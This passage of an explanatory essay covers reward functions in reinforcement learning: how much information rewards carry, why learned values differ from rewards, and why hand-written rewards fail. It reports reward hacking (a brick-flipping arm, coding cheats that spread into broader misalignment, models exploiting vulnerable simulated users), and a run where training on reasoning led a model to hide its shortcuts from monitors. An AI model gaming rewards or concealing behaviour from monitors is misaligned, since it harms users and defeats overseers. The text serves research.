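In the number-memorising experiment, the example contained only the answer, and supervised training easily outperformed reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to depend on how much irrelevant detail the examples contain. Another possible cause of the adapter results is that the model did not write the example solutions. Morris and colleagues note that supervised training might work differently with solutions that the model wrote itself.

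Another reply is that a pretrained model may need to change very little. If it can already do the arithmetic but often answers too soon, learning to write longer solutions could raise its score considerably. Morris and colleagues suggest that such a change in style may explain how 13 numbers can have such a large effect. If so, their result supports the view, discussed in the previous section, that most of the ability was present before reinforcement learning.

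A network with random weights doesn't have this advantage. If a task required the network to learn a billion bits from a pass-or-fail reward alone, the network would need at least a billion attempts, even at an ideal pass rate.

### Feedback beyond pass or fail

The limit of one bit per attempt applies only to rewards with two values. A reward with 16 equally likely grades can convey four bits. Ord notes that a reward given as a 32-bit number could in theory convey 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

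A reward for each token raises the limit much further. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student model writes a solution, and a stronger teacher model scores each token by the probability the teacher would have given it at that point. The article cites a comparison by the Qwen team in which reinforcement learning raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of chip time, while distillation from a teacher raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. The extra information comes from the teacher, though, so this method requires a model that can already do the task well.

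Error messages can provide extra information without a stronger teacher. In programming, a failed test can return the line where the program crashed and the input that caused it, which may be far more useful than a reward of 0. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use such messages in four steps:

1. The model attempts the problem.
2. The environment returns an error message or other feedback.
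3. The same model, now with the feedback in its input, computes how likely it would be to write each token of the original attempt.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens that look better in hindsight and lowers the probability of those that look worse.

The advantage for each possible token is

A = log [π(token | question, feedback) / π(token | question)]

where π is the probability that the model gives to the token, in both cases after the same earlier tokens. On a set of competitive programming problems, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 48.8% with this method, compared with 41.2% for a strong version of the usual pass-or-fail method. It also needed only a quarter as many attempts to match the other method's final accuracy.

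The method helped even when the environment returned only a score. In that case, the model compared its failed attempts with a successful attempt at the same question. Average accuracy on science and tool-use tasks was 70.2%, against 66.6% for the usual method. Since the environment gave no extra feedback, the usual method must have left some of the available information unused.

A higher information limit doesn't guarantee better learning. In the number-memorising experiment, a reward for being close to the target had more possible values than a reward for an exact match, but it worked much worse. The network needed 7,004 episodes when N was 10, and failed to learn within 10,000 episodes for larger N. The experimenter attributes this to the network collecting partial credit without finding the number. Gernitis saw a similar failure with rewards for reasoning steps. The model wrote more and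 more steps until it stopped giving answers.

### Where the rest of the policy comes from

The limit on the reward channel resembles the earlier limit on short reward functions. If the environment, the training code and all random seeds are fixed, a run with T pass-or-fail rewards can end in at most 2^T different policies, because only the sequence of rewards can vary. Each policy might still be much longer than T bits.

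In the 1,000-room building, suppose the designer wants the agent to follow an arbitrary table and gives a reward of 1 whenever it takes the listed door. The agent tries the doors in each room until it knows which one is right. If the first three fail, it must be the fourth, so the agent needs an average of 2.25 attempts per room, or about 2,250 rewards in total. The table contains 2,000 bits, and the agent can get them only from the reward. Step 3 is therefore correct, in the sense of reward information, for a policy that reflects only the designer's arbitrary choices.

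Now suppose the reward is 1 in the goal room and 0 elsewhere, and each door always leads to the same room. The agent can explore and write down where every door leads. With 4,000 doors and 1,000 possible destinations, its notes contain about 40,000 bits. Over the whole exploration, the rewards convey only about 10 bits, which are enough to identify the goal room. The agent can then compute the best door in every room, which typically gives a table of nearly 2,000 bits. **The limit on reward information therefore restricts what the agent learns through the reward, but it does not restrict the complexity of the final policy.**

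This agrees with Harwood and colleagues' theorem about optimal tables. They also describe an earlier theorem, which shows that if an agent performs well on a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains an approximate description of the whole environment.

The proof in *LoRA Without Regret* is compatible with this, because it limits only how much an update can reveal about the reward function. Thinking Machines Lab notes that an agent could learn much more from each episode if it also learned to predict its observations. Even an ordinary policy-gradient update depends on observations. When an agent reaches the goal after 50 steps, a single reward changes its behaviour in up to 50 rooms, and where the doors led determines which rooms.

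Some of the policy's complexity may also come from chance. If many routes lead to the goal equally fast, the agent may keep whichever one it happened to find first. Describing its choices could take many bits, even though neither the reward nor the doors required those particular choices. Computation can also add usable structure. For example, AlphaZero's search turned the rules of chess into detailed targets for the network.

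In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) distinguish the information an agent receives from the information it needs. They define the bit-equivalent of a level of reward as the least information about the environment that lets an agent achieve that level on average. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly among four doors, and each door gives a fixed reward, which can be any number between 0 and 1. A single reward with unlimited decimal places conveys infinitely many bits, but the agent needs at most two bits to choose the best door.

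They also prove that a pass-or-fail reward can support learning that never ends. In their example, an agent can turn on any finite number of switches in an infinite row. Each switch has a hidden value, usually negative but sometimes positive, and an attempt is more likely to succeed when the values of the chosen switches add up to a higher total. There are always more good switches to find. With a suitable learning method, the useful information behind the agent's choices keeps growing in proportion to the number of attempts.

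## Can an agent's learned values be more complex than its reward function?

A complex policy can serve a simple goal. AlphaZero's network encodes a great deal of knowledge about chess, but AlphaZero uses all of it to win. An agent's goals might therefore be as simple as its reward function, even if its policy is far more complex.

The reward function scores the agent from outside. It is usually part of the training code and often stops running once the trained agent is in use. An agent's learned values are what it steers towards or away from when it has a choice, including in situations it never met in training. Training produces these values, but nothing guarantees they match the reward function.

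### How an agent learns what to value

Many reinforcement learning agents are actor-critic learners, which have two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each state. Write V̂(s) for the critic's estimate. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, the learner computes

δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

If δ is positive, the step turned out better than the critic had predicted. The critic then raises V̂(s) by a fraction of δ, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. If δ is negative, the critic lowers V̂(s) and the actor becomes less likely to repeat the action.

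Suppose an agent in the 1,000-room building starts with a value estimate of 0 for every room, γ is 0.99, the learning rate is 0.1, and each run ends at the goal. When the agent steps from room 12 into the goal, δ = 1 and the estimate for room 12 rises to 0.1. If it later enters room 12 from room 80, it gets no reward, but δ = 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, so it becomes more likely to choose the door to room 12 again. After enough training, the critic may have hundreds of different estimates, although the reward function has only two values.

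A neural-network critic bases its estimates on what the agent sees. If a red carpet led to the goal throughout training, the critic might assign high values to red carpets. In a new building where red carpets lead to a cupboard, its estimates would be wrong until further training corrected them. As *Reward Function Design* points out, agents that plan ahead generally use the critic to judge a plan, because the reward function can only score what has already happened. An inventive plan is likely to lead to unfamiliar situations, where the critic is least reliable.

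A discussion of *Human preferences as RL critic values* gives the example of someone who has never taken heroin and may want to avoid it, although their brain's reward circuitry would respond strongly to the drug. If we examined only that circuitry, we would wrongly conclude that the person valued heroin. They learned their aversion to it over their life.

### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, even though the reward function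 had been correct throughout. This is goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably collected most of its coins by accident. It may have done slightly better than the program only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

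The actor and the critic had also learned different things from the reward for coins, with the critic favouring the wall at the end of the level and the actor going right. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's estimates on 950 images and found them much higher at the end of the level, while the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they let the agent walk through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before it, but the actor continued through in all 114 cases where it got that far.

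CoinRun shows that learned values can differ from the reward, but not that they can be more complex, because "go right" is no more complex than "get the coin" and was apparently easier to learn. The goal was easy to correct without changing the reward function. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins placed throughout the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

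Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary algorithm to generate two reward functions that fitted the training levels. A person needed only one bit to indicate which was right. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that agents learned values covering much more than their reward did. The study trained 108 agents in mazes, with a reward of +1 for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, and −0.1 for every other step. Most agents trained on one object and then on another. Afterwards, each agent faced every pair from a set of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen.

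An agent rewarded for one or two objects ranked 24 objects fairly consistently, even though training had not determined how it should choose between two unfamiliar ones. Brown and Young scored each object using three-quarters of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

The ranking also depended on the agent's history, so the latest reward function alone doesn't determine what an agent values. Features of the first object remained attractive after the second stage of training, even if they brought no reward in that stage. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final ranking considerably.

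These rankings may still have short descriptions, because Brown and Young predicted them well with a model that had only a few parameters. The rankings partly reflect the learner's tendencies. These agents' choices usually depended more on shape than on colour, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The earlier description-length bound also applies to learned values, but it counts the environment and the training code as well as the reward.

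### What a reward does to an agent

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) says he thinks it is a mistake to treat the reward function as a statement of what the agent will want. He gives the example of a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. Pressing the button might even make the robot care less about rubbish, so a robot that cares about rubbish has a reason not to press it.

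Turner argues that training selects equally for agents that want reward and agents that want anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, then agents that want reward, to reach the goal, or to reach red objects will all get the same reward. Turner is responding to the objection that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it.

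Some algorithms provably converge to a policy that maximises reward, but only if the agent tries everything often enough. Turner argues that no sensible agent in the real world would explore like this, because some actions are fatal and others, like taking addictive drugs, would change what it wants.

Turner later limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. It is for AIXI, which maximises predicted reward by definition. Turner has become less sceptical that language models could seek reward. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it.

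If an agent came to want reward for its own sake, its goal might be simpler than the reward function. "Make this number as high as possible" is a short description even if the rule that produces the number is very long. If Turner is right, the agent will instead value things that accompanied reward in training, and there may be many of them.

### The simple criterion of natural selection

Turner's reply also appeals to evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an organism passes on its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives who share them. Yet people care about many other things, such as food and love, and few try to maximise their fitness.

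Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, discussed this question in a comment on Byrnes's *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020). The essay describes an experiment in which a lever appeared shortly before a device squirted very salty water into a rat's mouth. The rats disliked the water, but when they became short of salt for the first time in their lives, they ran to the lever and nibbled it, although this had no effect.

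Evolution gave rats machinery that is much more complex than the criterion it selected for. Yudkowsky argues that this criterion was only fitness, which rats have no concept of, so evolution did not give the rats the simple goal "eat salt when you need it". The machinery can, among other things, make a rat want something it has never enjoyed. It seems simple to us because ours is similar, which makes it easy to imagine what the rat wants.

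Reinforcement learning and natural selection both change a system according to its results, without necessarily giving it any idea of the criterion. Both can produce a system that pursues proxies, which are things that usually go with success. Proxies can be easier to learn from, because an animal can taste within seconds that food is rich, while its number of descendants takes years to become clear. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work which found that agents with limited experience often earn more of the true reward if they train on a proxy.

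However, natural selection changes genomes, while reinforcement learning changes the network that chooses the actions. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, replied to Yudkowsky that the designers of a future AI might play the role of the genome. They would write a learning algorithm and a reward function, and the AI would learn its goals, as a person does. Their reward function would then correspond to the brain's innate reward system, not to fitness. *Two notions of a goal* similarly argues that people start life with very few goals and learn the rest from feedback.

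Designers also have much more control than natural selection does. They can give feedback after every action, test the agent in new situations and change its training, as the CoinRun researchers did by moving some of the coins.

Fitness is simple to define, but an animal's fitness depends on its predators, its food and the other members of its species, so its complicated motives may reflect a complicated environment. Evolution is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that a simple criterion can only produce simple motives, but it is weaker evidence about which motives a trained agent will have.

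### The brain's own reward function

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, starts with little knowledge and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains innate rules. Some of these rules control reflexes, and others send rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. For example, when the body runs short of food, the hypothalamus produces hunger, makes eating more rewarding and reduces fertility.

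The human hypothalamus makes up about 0.3% of the brain. Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that reasonably complete pseudocode (an informal version of a program) for it would take a few thousand lines, and certainly not millions. At 40 characters per line, 3,000 lines would take up 120 kilobytes. The brain's reward function could be smaller or larger than this, because the hypothalamus also does other work and the brainstem has drives of its own. But all innate drives have to fit in the genome, which has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and also describes the rest of the body.

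The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone emphasises how complex the innate part is. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI researchers like mathematically simple training signals, such as a score for predicting the next token. He suspects evolution built many specific signals for different parts of the brain and different stages of development.

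In an essay for Asterisk, Marblestone explains that an animal that learned only from its own survival and reproduction would die before it learned much, which is the problem of sparse rewards again. Its brain therefore rewards intermediate steps, such as finding food, keeping warm and playing. If Marblestone is right, animals may need a complicated reward system because they get so few attempts, and not because complex behaviour always requires a complex reward.

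Byrnes and Marblestone disagree less than it first seems. Marblestone also thinks that the innate rules could have a compact specification, and Patel suggests that a thousand rewards of one line each would take up little of the genome. A few thousand lines is long for a reward function but short for a description of everything an adult cares about. Marblestone relies on Byrnes's theory to explain the difference, and illustrates it with a fear of spiders:

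1. An innate circuit detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body, and triggers a flinch.
2. Another circuit receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch.
3. The cortex has learned the concept of a spider, which is often active just before a flinch, so the predictor starts to respond to it.
4. Later, the word "spider" is enough to set off part of the same reaction.

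The innate rule contains nothing about words. Similarly, someone can feel ashamed of a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, although no gene contains the concept of a scientist. On this theory, learned predictors help determine what the brain finds rewarding. Learned values are far more complex than the innate rules alone, but if we count the predictors as part of the reward function, it also becomes more complex during a person's life. Marblestone describes the theory as far from validated in its details.

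Counts of cell types provide some evidence that the innate part is complicated. Researchers have measured which genes are active in millions of individual cells from mouse brains and grouped similar cells together. Chen and Macosko (2026) report in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that the greatest variety of neurons is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The cortex and cerebellum have many more neurons, but these are largely repeats of the same types.

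Chen and Macosko argue that a learning system can grow by copying one design, while each innate rule needs its own circuit. Marblestone adds that genes can wire up such a circuit more easily if its cells carry distinctive proteins that let them recognise one another. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells can cause thirst, itching or nausea, which suggests that at least some cell types serve specific drives.

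But the count doesn't measure the complexity of the reward function, because many of these cells control reflexes and bodily functions. The circuit for swallowing, for example, coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing and might account for several cell types without producing any reward. The number of types also doesn't show how the cells connect or what they compute. The Transmitter's *Cell types* includes an argument that researchers need to combine genetic classification with recordings of brain activity. Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with the idea of the two subsystems and thank Marblestone for his advice, so their interpretation is not independent support for the theory.

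### Cheating that spreads

Language models learn a great deal about human behaviour before reinforcement learning starts, so rewarding one kind of behaviour can affect others. In a 2025 study, Anthropic examined models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, a form of reward hacking (scoring highly on a reward function without doing what its designers wanted). *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports that the cheating led to misaligned behaviour more generally, in safety tests and in realistic tasks where the models acted as agents. More varied safety training was one of several remedies that worked.

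The coding rewards did not require any of this wider misbehaviour, so the models had learned more than the rewards specified. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that Anthropic used closed models and published few training details, which makes it hard to reproduce the results or to know whether they apply to other models.

An experiment by Betley and colleagues, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises, suggests where the additional complexity might come from. They fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, without reinforcement learning. The models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to ordinary questions. This didn't happen when the training data presented the flawed code as educational, so the flaws alone cannot explain the change. Perhaps the models had learned from human writing that people who secretly write unsafe code tend to have other bad motives, and fine-tuning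 strengthened that whole pattern. In that case, most of the complexity came from pretraining.

Eshuijs and colleagues also ran their own experiments on 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The reward was a simulated user's satisfaction, and half of the users wanted harmful encouragement or agreement. One trained model urged an aspiring fashion model to take up smoking to stay thin, but suggested healthier ways to manage stress to a cautious new parent. When the models acted as life coaches, larger ones were less likely to exploit vulnerable users (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). With general requests for advice and with political questions, larger models were more likely to exploit them (+0.81 and +0.72).

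This reward function was fairly complex, because it used another language model with 8 billion parameters to simulate the users' satisfaction. Models could still earn a high score in different ways. In the life-coaching task, some gave harmful encouragement, while others found safe answers that pleased the simulated users about as much.

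## Why do hand-written rewards fail as tasks become intricate?

A reward function can be far shorter than the policy it trains, so designers don't have to write down everything an agent will learn. If people cannot write good rewards for intricate tasks, as step 5 of the argument holds, the main reason must be something other than length. In practice, most designers work in a loop:

1. Describe the behaviour they want.
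2. Write code that turns the description into a number.
3. Train an agent on that number.
4. Inspect what the agent does.
5. Revise the code and train again.

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Each step of that process can fail in a different way.

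### Pricing a description

Suppose a designer wants a robot arm to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. A person given this request would also know not to crush the brick or sweep everything else off the table. The arm learns only from the reward, so the designer has to think of each unwanted side effect and set a penalty for it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* repeats an earlier complaint that it is hard to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

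Even a sensible-looking penalty can spoil training. Suppose a successful stack earns 1, a dropped brick loses 0.2, and the untrained arm drops the brick in 90% of its attempts. An attempt then earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08 on average, while leaving the brick alone earns 0. Skilled stacking would earn more than doing nothing, as the designer intended, since an arm that dropped only 1% of its bricks would average 0.988 per attempt. But the untrained arm may learn to leave the brick alone before it acquires that skill.

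The designer also has to choose between a sparse and a dense reward. "1 if the red brick rests on the blue one, otherwise 0" is sparse and easy to write, because it only has to recognise success. But an arm that moves at random will almost never stack two bricks, so it gets almost no feedback to learn from. A dense reward can give the arm points for moving its hand towards the brick, gripping it, lifting it and lining it up. The arm then gets feedback from its first movements, but the designer must assign a value to every kind of partial success, including kinds that nobody has imagined.

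In their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A dense reward usually communicates both. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto themselves depart from this advice when they give one of the textbook's agents a bonus for exploration.

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind trained a simulated arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The proxy reward, meaning the one actually used in training, was the height of the red brick's bottom face. Stacking the brick raises that face one brick's height above the table, but so does turning the brick upside down. The arm hacked the reward by learning to flip the brick over instead of stacking it.

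A graph of the arm's rising score would have looked like progress, and only someone watching the arm could tell that it had not stacked anything. The designers could add a condition that the brick must stay upright, but the arm might then learn to prop it against the blue one. A more intricate task has more intermediate stages to score, and each gives the learner similar ways to earn reward without doing the task. Theorems establish when an imperfect proxy is good enough, but a designer has to notice the imperfection before applying them.

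### Bonuses that change the goal

One compromise, called reward shaping, is to keep the sparse reward and add bonuses that guide the agent towards it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the early experiments, in which the agent earned a bonus for riding towards the goal but received no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point, because it could collect the bonus again on every lap.

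The same thing can happen with only three states. Suppose room A leads to room B, and room B leads either back to A or on to the goal G, where the run ends. Entering the goal earns 1, every other step earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that goes straight from A to the goal gets a discounted return of 0.9, while one that keeps walking between A and B gets 0.

To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step from A to B. Going straight to the goal now earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Walking back and forth between A and B forever earns 0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) ≈ 2.63, so the best policy never enters the goal.

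Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state seems, and adds the following bonus to every step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state, but has to pay when it moves back. With Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ(G) = 0, the three rooms give these figures:

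| | Fixed bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Step from A to B | +0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = +0.45 |
| Step from B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Step from B to G | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Total for going straight to the goal | 1.4 | 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9 |
| Total for walking back and forth forever | 2.63 | 0 |

The potential-based bonus leaves both totals exactly as they were without any bonus. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over a run of T steps that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

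[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the run ends in a state with a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The same is true if the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero. All policies that start in s₀ therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

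*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps on a loop can earn positive bonuses, like the step from A to B, but the discounted sum of bonuses over the whole run is the same for every policy. This corrects a common overstatement of the result, that an agent earns no bonus on a loop.

The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Suppose room B also has a side exit that ends the run without reward, and the designer gives it a potential of 2. An agent that leaves through it keeps a bonus of 0.9² × 2 = 1.62, more than the 0.9 for reaching the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore requires a potential of zero for every state in which a run can end.

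Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus for steps is safe in every environment, though others can be safe in a particular one. A fixed bonus of 0.1 would do no harm in the three rooms, since going straight to the goal would earn 1.0 and walking back and forth only about 0.53. But to be sure of this, the designer has to know which loops the environment allows, and an intricate environment may have more loops than anyone can check.

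The formula does not help the designer choose Φ. The ideal Φ is V, the highest expected total reward from each state, but the designer rarely knows V. For a grid where each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues roughly estimated V as the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) reports that experiments in mazes worked better with the length of the shortest path to the goal than with a simple distance. The designer needs a map of the maze to compute that length. A helpful dense reward often has to contain such facts, which the agent would have to discover for itself under a sparse reward.

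A guarantee about the optimal policy also doesn't cover the learning process. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit of shaping depends on the learner's initial estimates, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase that benefit. In the three-room example, adding 1 to the potentials of A and B lowers the bonus for each step between them by 0.1. If the learner's estimates all start at 0, the doors it has tried may look worse than those it hasn't, so it explores more. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* adds that the agent may still enter dangerous states while it learns.

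Having a language model write the reward doesn't remove the difficulty. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tested such rewards on sparse tasks, with components such as penalties for making no progress. These rewards did not follow the potential-based formula, so they lacked its guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. The paper warns that a bonus repeated at every step can teach an agent to put off finishing, and that even a one-time bonus can change which route it prefers. It is safer to let a model that understands images supply only Φ, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* does, because the model's mistakes can make the bonus less helpful but cannot change the optimal policy.

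### How experts choose the numbers

Booth and colleagues also watched experts design rewards for a small task with a known correct answer. An agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many as possible of its 200 steps not being hungry, and it is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. It can only eat when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The designer picks four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

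| | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own measure of success | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One expert's reward | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |

The 30 participants came from four US research universities and included 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and could train agents and revise these choices within the hour. The first 12 worked with a 6 × 6 grid, but they struggled so much that the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

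Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed at the task in some layouts. 83% of the rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when the two were as far apart as possible. A designer who tested only an easy layout would have missed the problem.

The reward in the table makes the agent stand at the water and drink forever. While it stays there, it keeps earning 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. On the smaller grid, the walk to the food can take nine steps, and the agent has only a 39% chance of walking that far without becoming thirsty. Once thirsty, it loses 1 at each step until it gets back to the water.

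The expert who wrote this reward had reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be hungry than thirsty. 83% of the participants ranked states by how good they seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. An agent can collect a reward at every step, so giving a mediocre state a mediocre reward can encourage the agent to stay there.

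The participants could have avoided the problem by using the task's own measure as the reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% changed it to guide the agent. **In this study, the simplest reward was correct until the experts added to it.** If rewards failed because they were too simple, one would expect the opposite.

Participants also ran into trouble when they revised their rewards. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and could change the algorithm and its settings at the same time. The researchers later tested all of these rewards with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of the algorithms. One of them had tried a reward that gave 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 training runs,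 but submitted one that gave 1,031 with the same algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because a reward chosen through trial and error may suit only the set-up in which the designer tried it. Their criterion is generous, though, since a reward had to do better with only one of the three algorithms to count.

A larger computer experiment supports the same conclusion. Agents were trained with 5,196 different rewards and different values of the discount factor γ, and the rewards were ranked by how well the agents did. The rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. A reward that looks good after many revisions may therefore need revising again when someone changes the learning algorithm.

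This was one toy task, and professional teams have far more than an hour. But they also deal with many more than four numbers, and they usually have no known correct answer to compare their reward with.

### Revisions that hide the problem

When designers find a hack, the obvious revision is to penalise it. The agent can then avoid the penalty either by giving up the hack or by hiding it from whatever assigns the penalty. If the hack still brings reward, the agent may get more reward by hiding it than by giving it up.

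Google saw something similar in a small run that applied training pressure directly to a language model's written reasoning, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run did not contribute to any released model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

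Signs of shortcuts in the finished solutions rose by 26% during training, so the model had not simply become more honest. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence about shortcuts. The comparison does not show that this pressure also caused the increase in shortcuts.

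Such training also makes later cheating harder to detect, because people often look for it in a language model's written reasoning. A designer who measured only how often the model mentioned shortcuts would have judged the run a success. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google's policy of avoiding training directly against its own monitors, so that the reasoning remains useful for monitoring.

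Developers can still make reward hacking much rarer. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in 25 scenarios where a model could raise its score without completing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. These results don't show whether better rewards or some other part of the training made the difference, and they leave out any hacks that the tests didn't detect.

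### Tasks that no ordinary reward captures

In the failures described so far, a more careful designer could have written a better reward. But as mentioned earlier, some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, which can depend only on the current state and action.

The smallest counterexample in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* has two states and two actions, like two rooms with two doors each. The task is to use door 1 in either room and door 2 in the other, so two of the four policies are acceptable.

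The proof is easiest to follow if every door leads to the other room. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for doors 1 and 2 in room A, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards for the doors in room B. An agent that starts in A alternates between the rooms, so its first two steps determine how its policy ranks:

| Door in A | Door in B | Acceptable? | Reward for two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | yes | a₁ + γb₂ |
| 2 | 1 | yes | a₂ + γb₁ |
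| 1 | 1 | no | a₁ + γb₁ |
| 2 | 2 | no | a₂ + γb₂ |

The two acceptable policies together earn a₁ + a₂ + γ(b₁ + b₂), and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, these sums could not be equal. So no choice of the four numbers expresses the task, even though the instruction is simple. The reward scores each door separately, so it can't capture a task that depends on the combination. "Always move in the same direction" can't be expressed as a reward on a grid for a similar reason, if the state records only the agent's position.

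Some tasks can be specified with a reward only if the acceptable policies are allowed to earn different returns. Suppose the agent may use door 2 in at most one of the two rooms, so three of the four policies are acceptable. Any reward that makes all three optimal makes the fourth optimal too. But if door 1 earns 1 in each room and door 2 earns 0, the acceptable policies earn 1 + γ, 1 and γ over two steps, and the unacceptable one earns 0. An agent trained on this reward will favour one of the acceptable policies, which may be all the designer needs.

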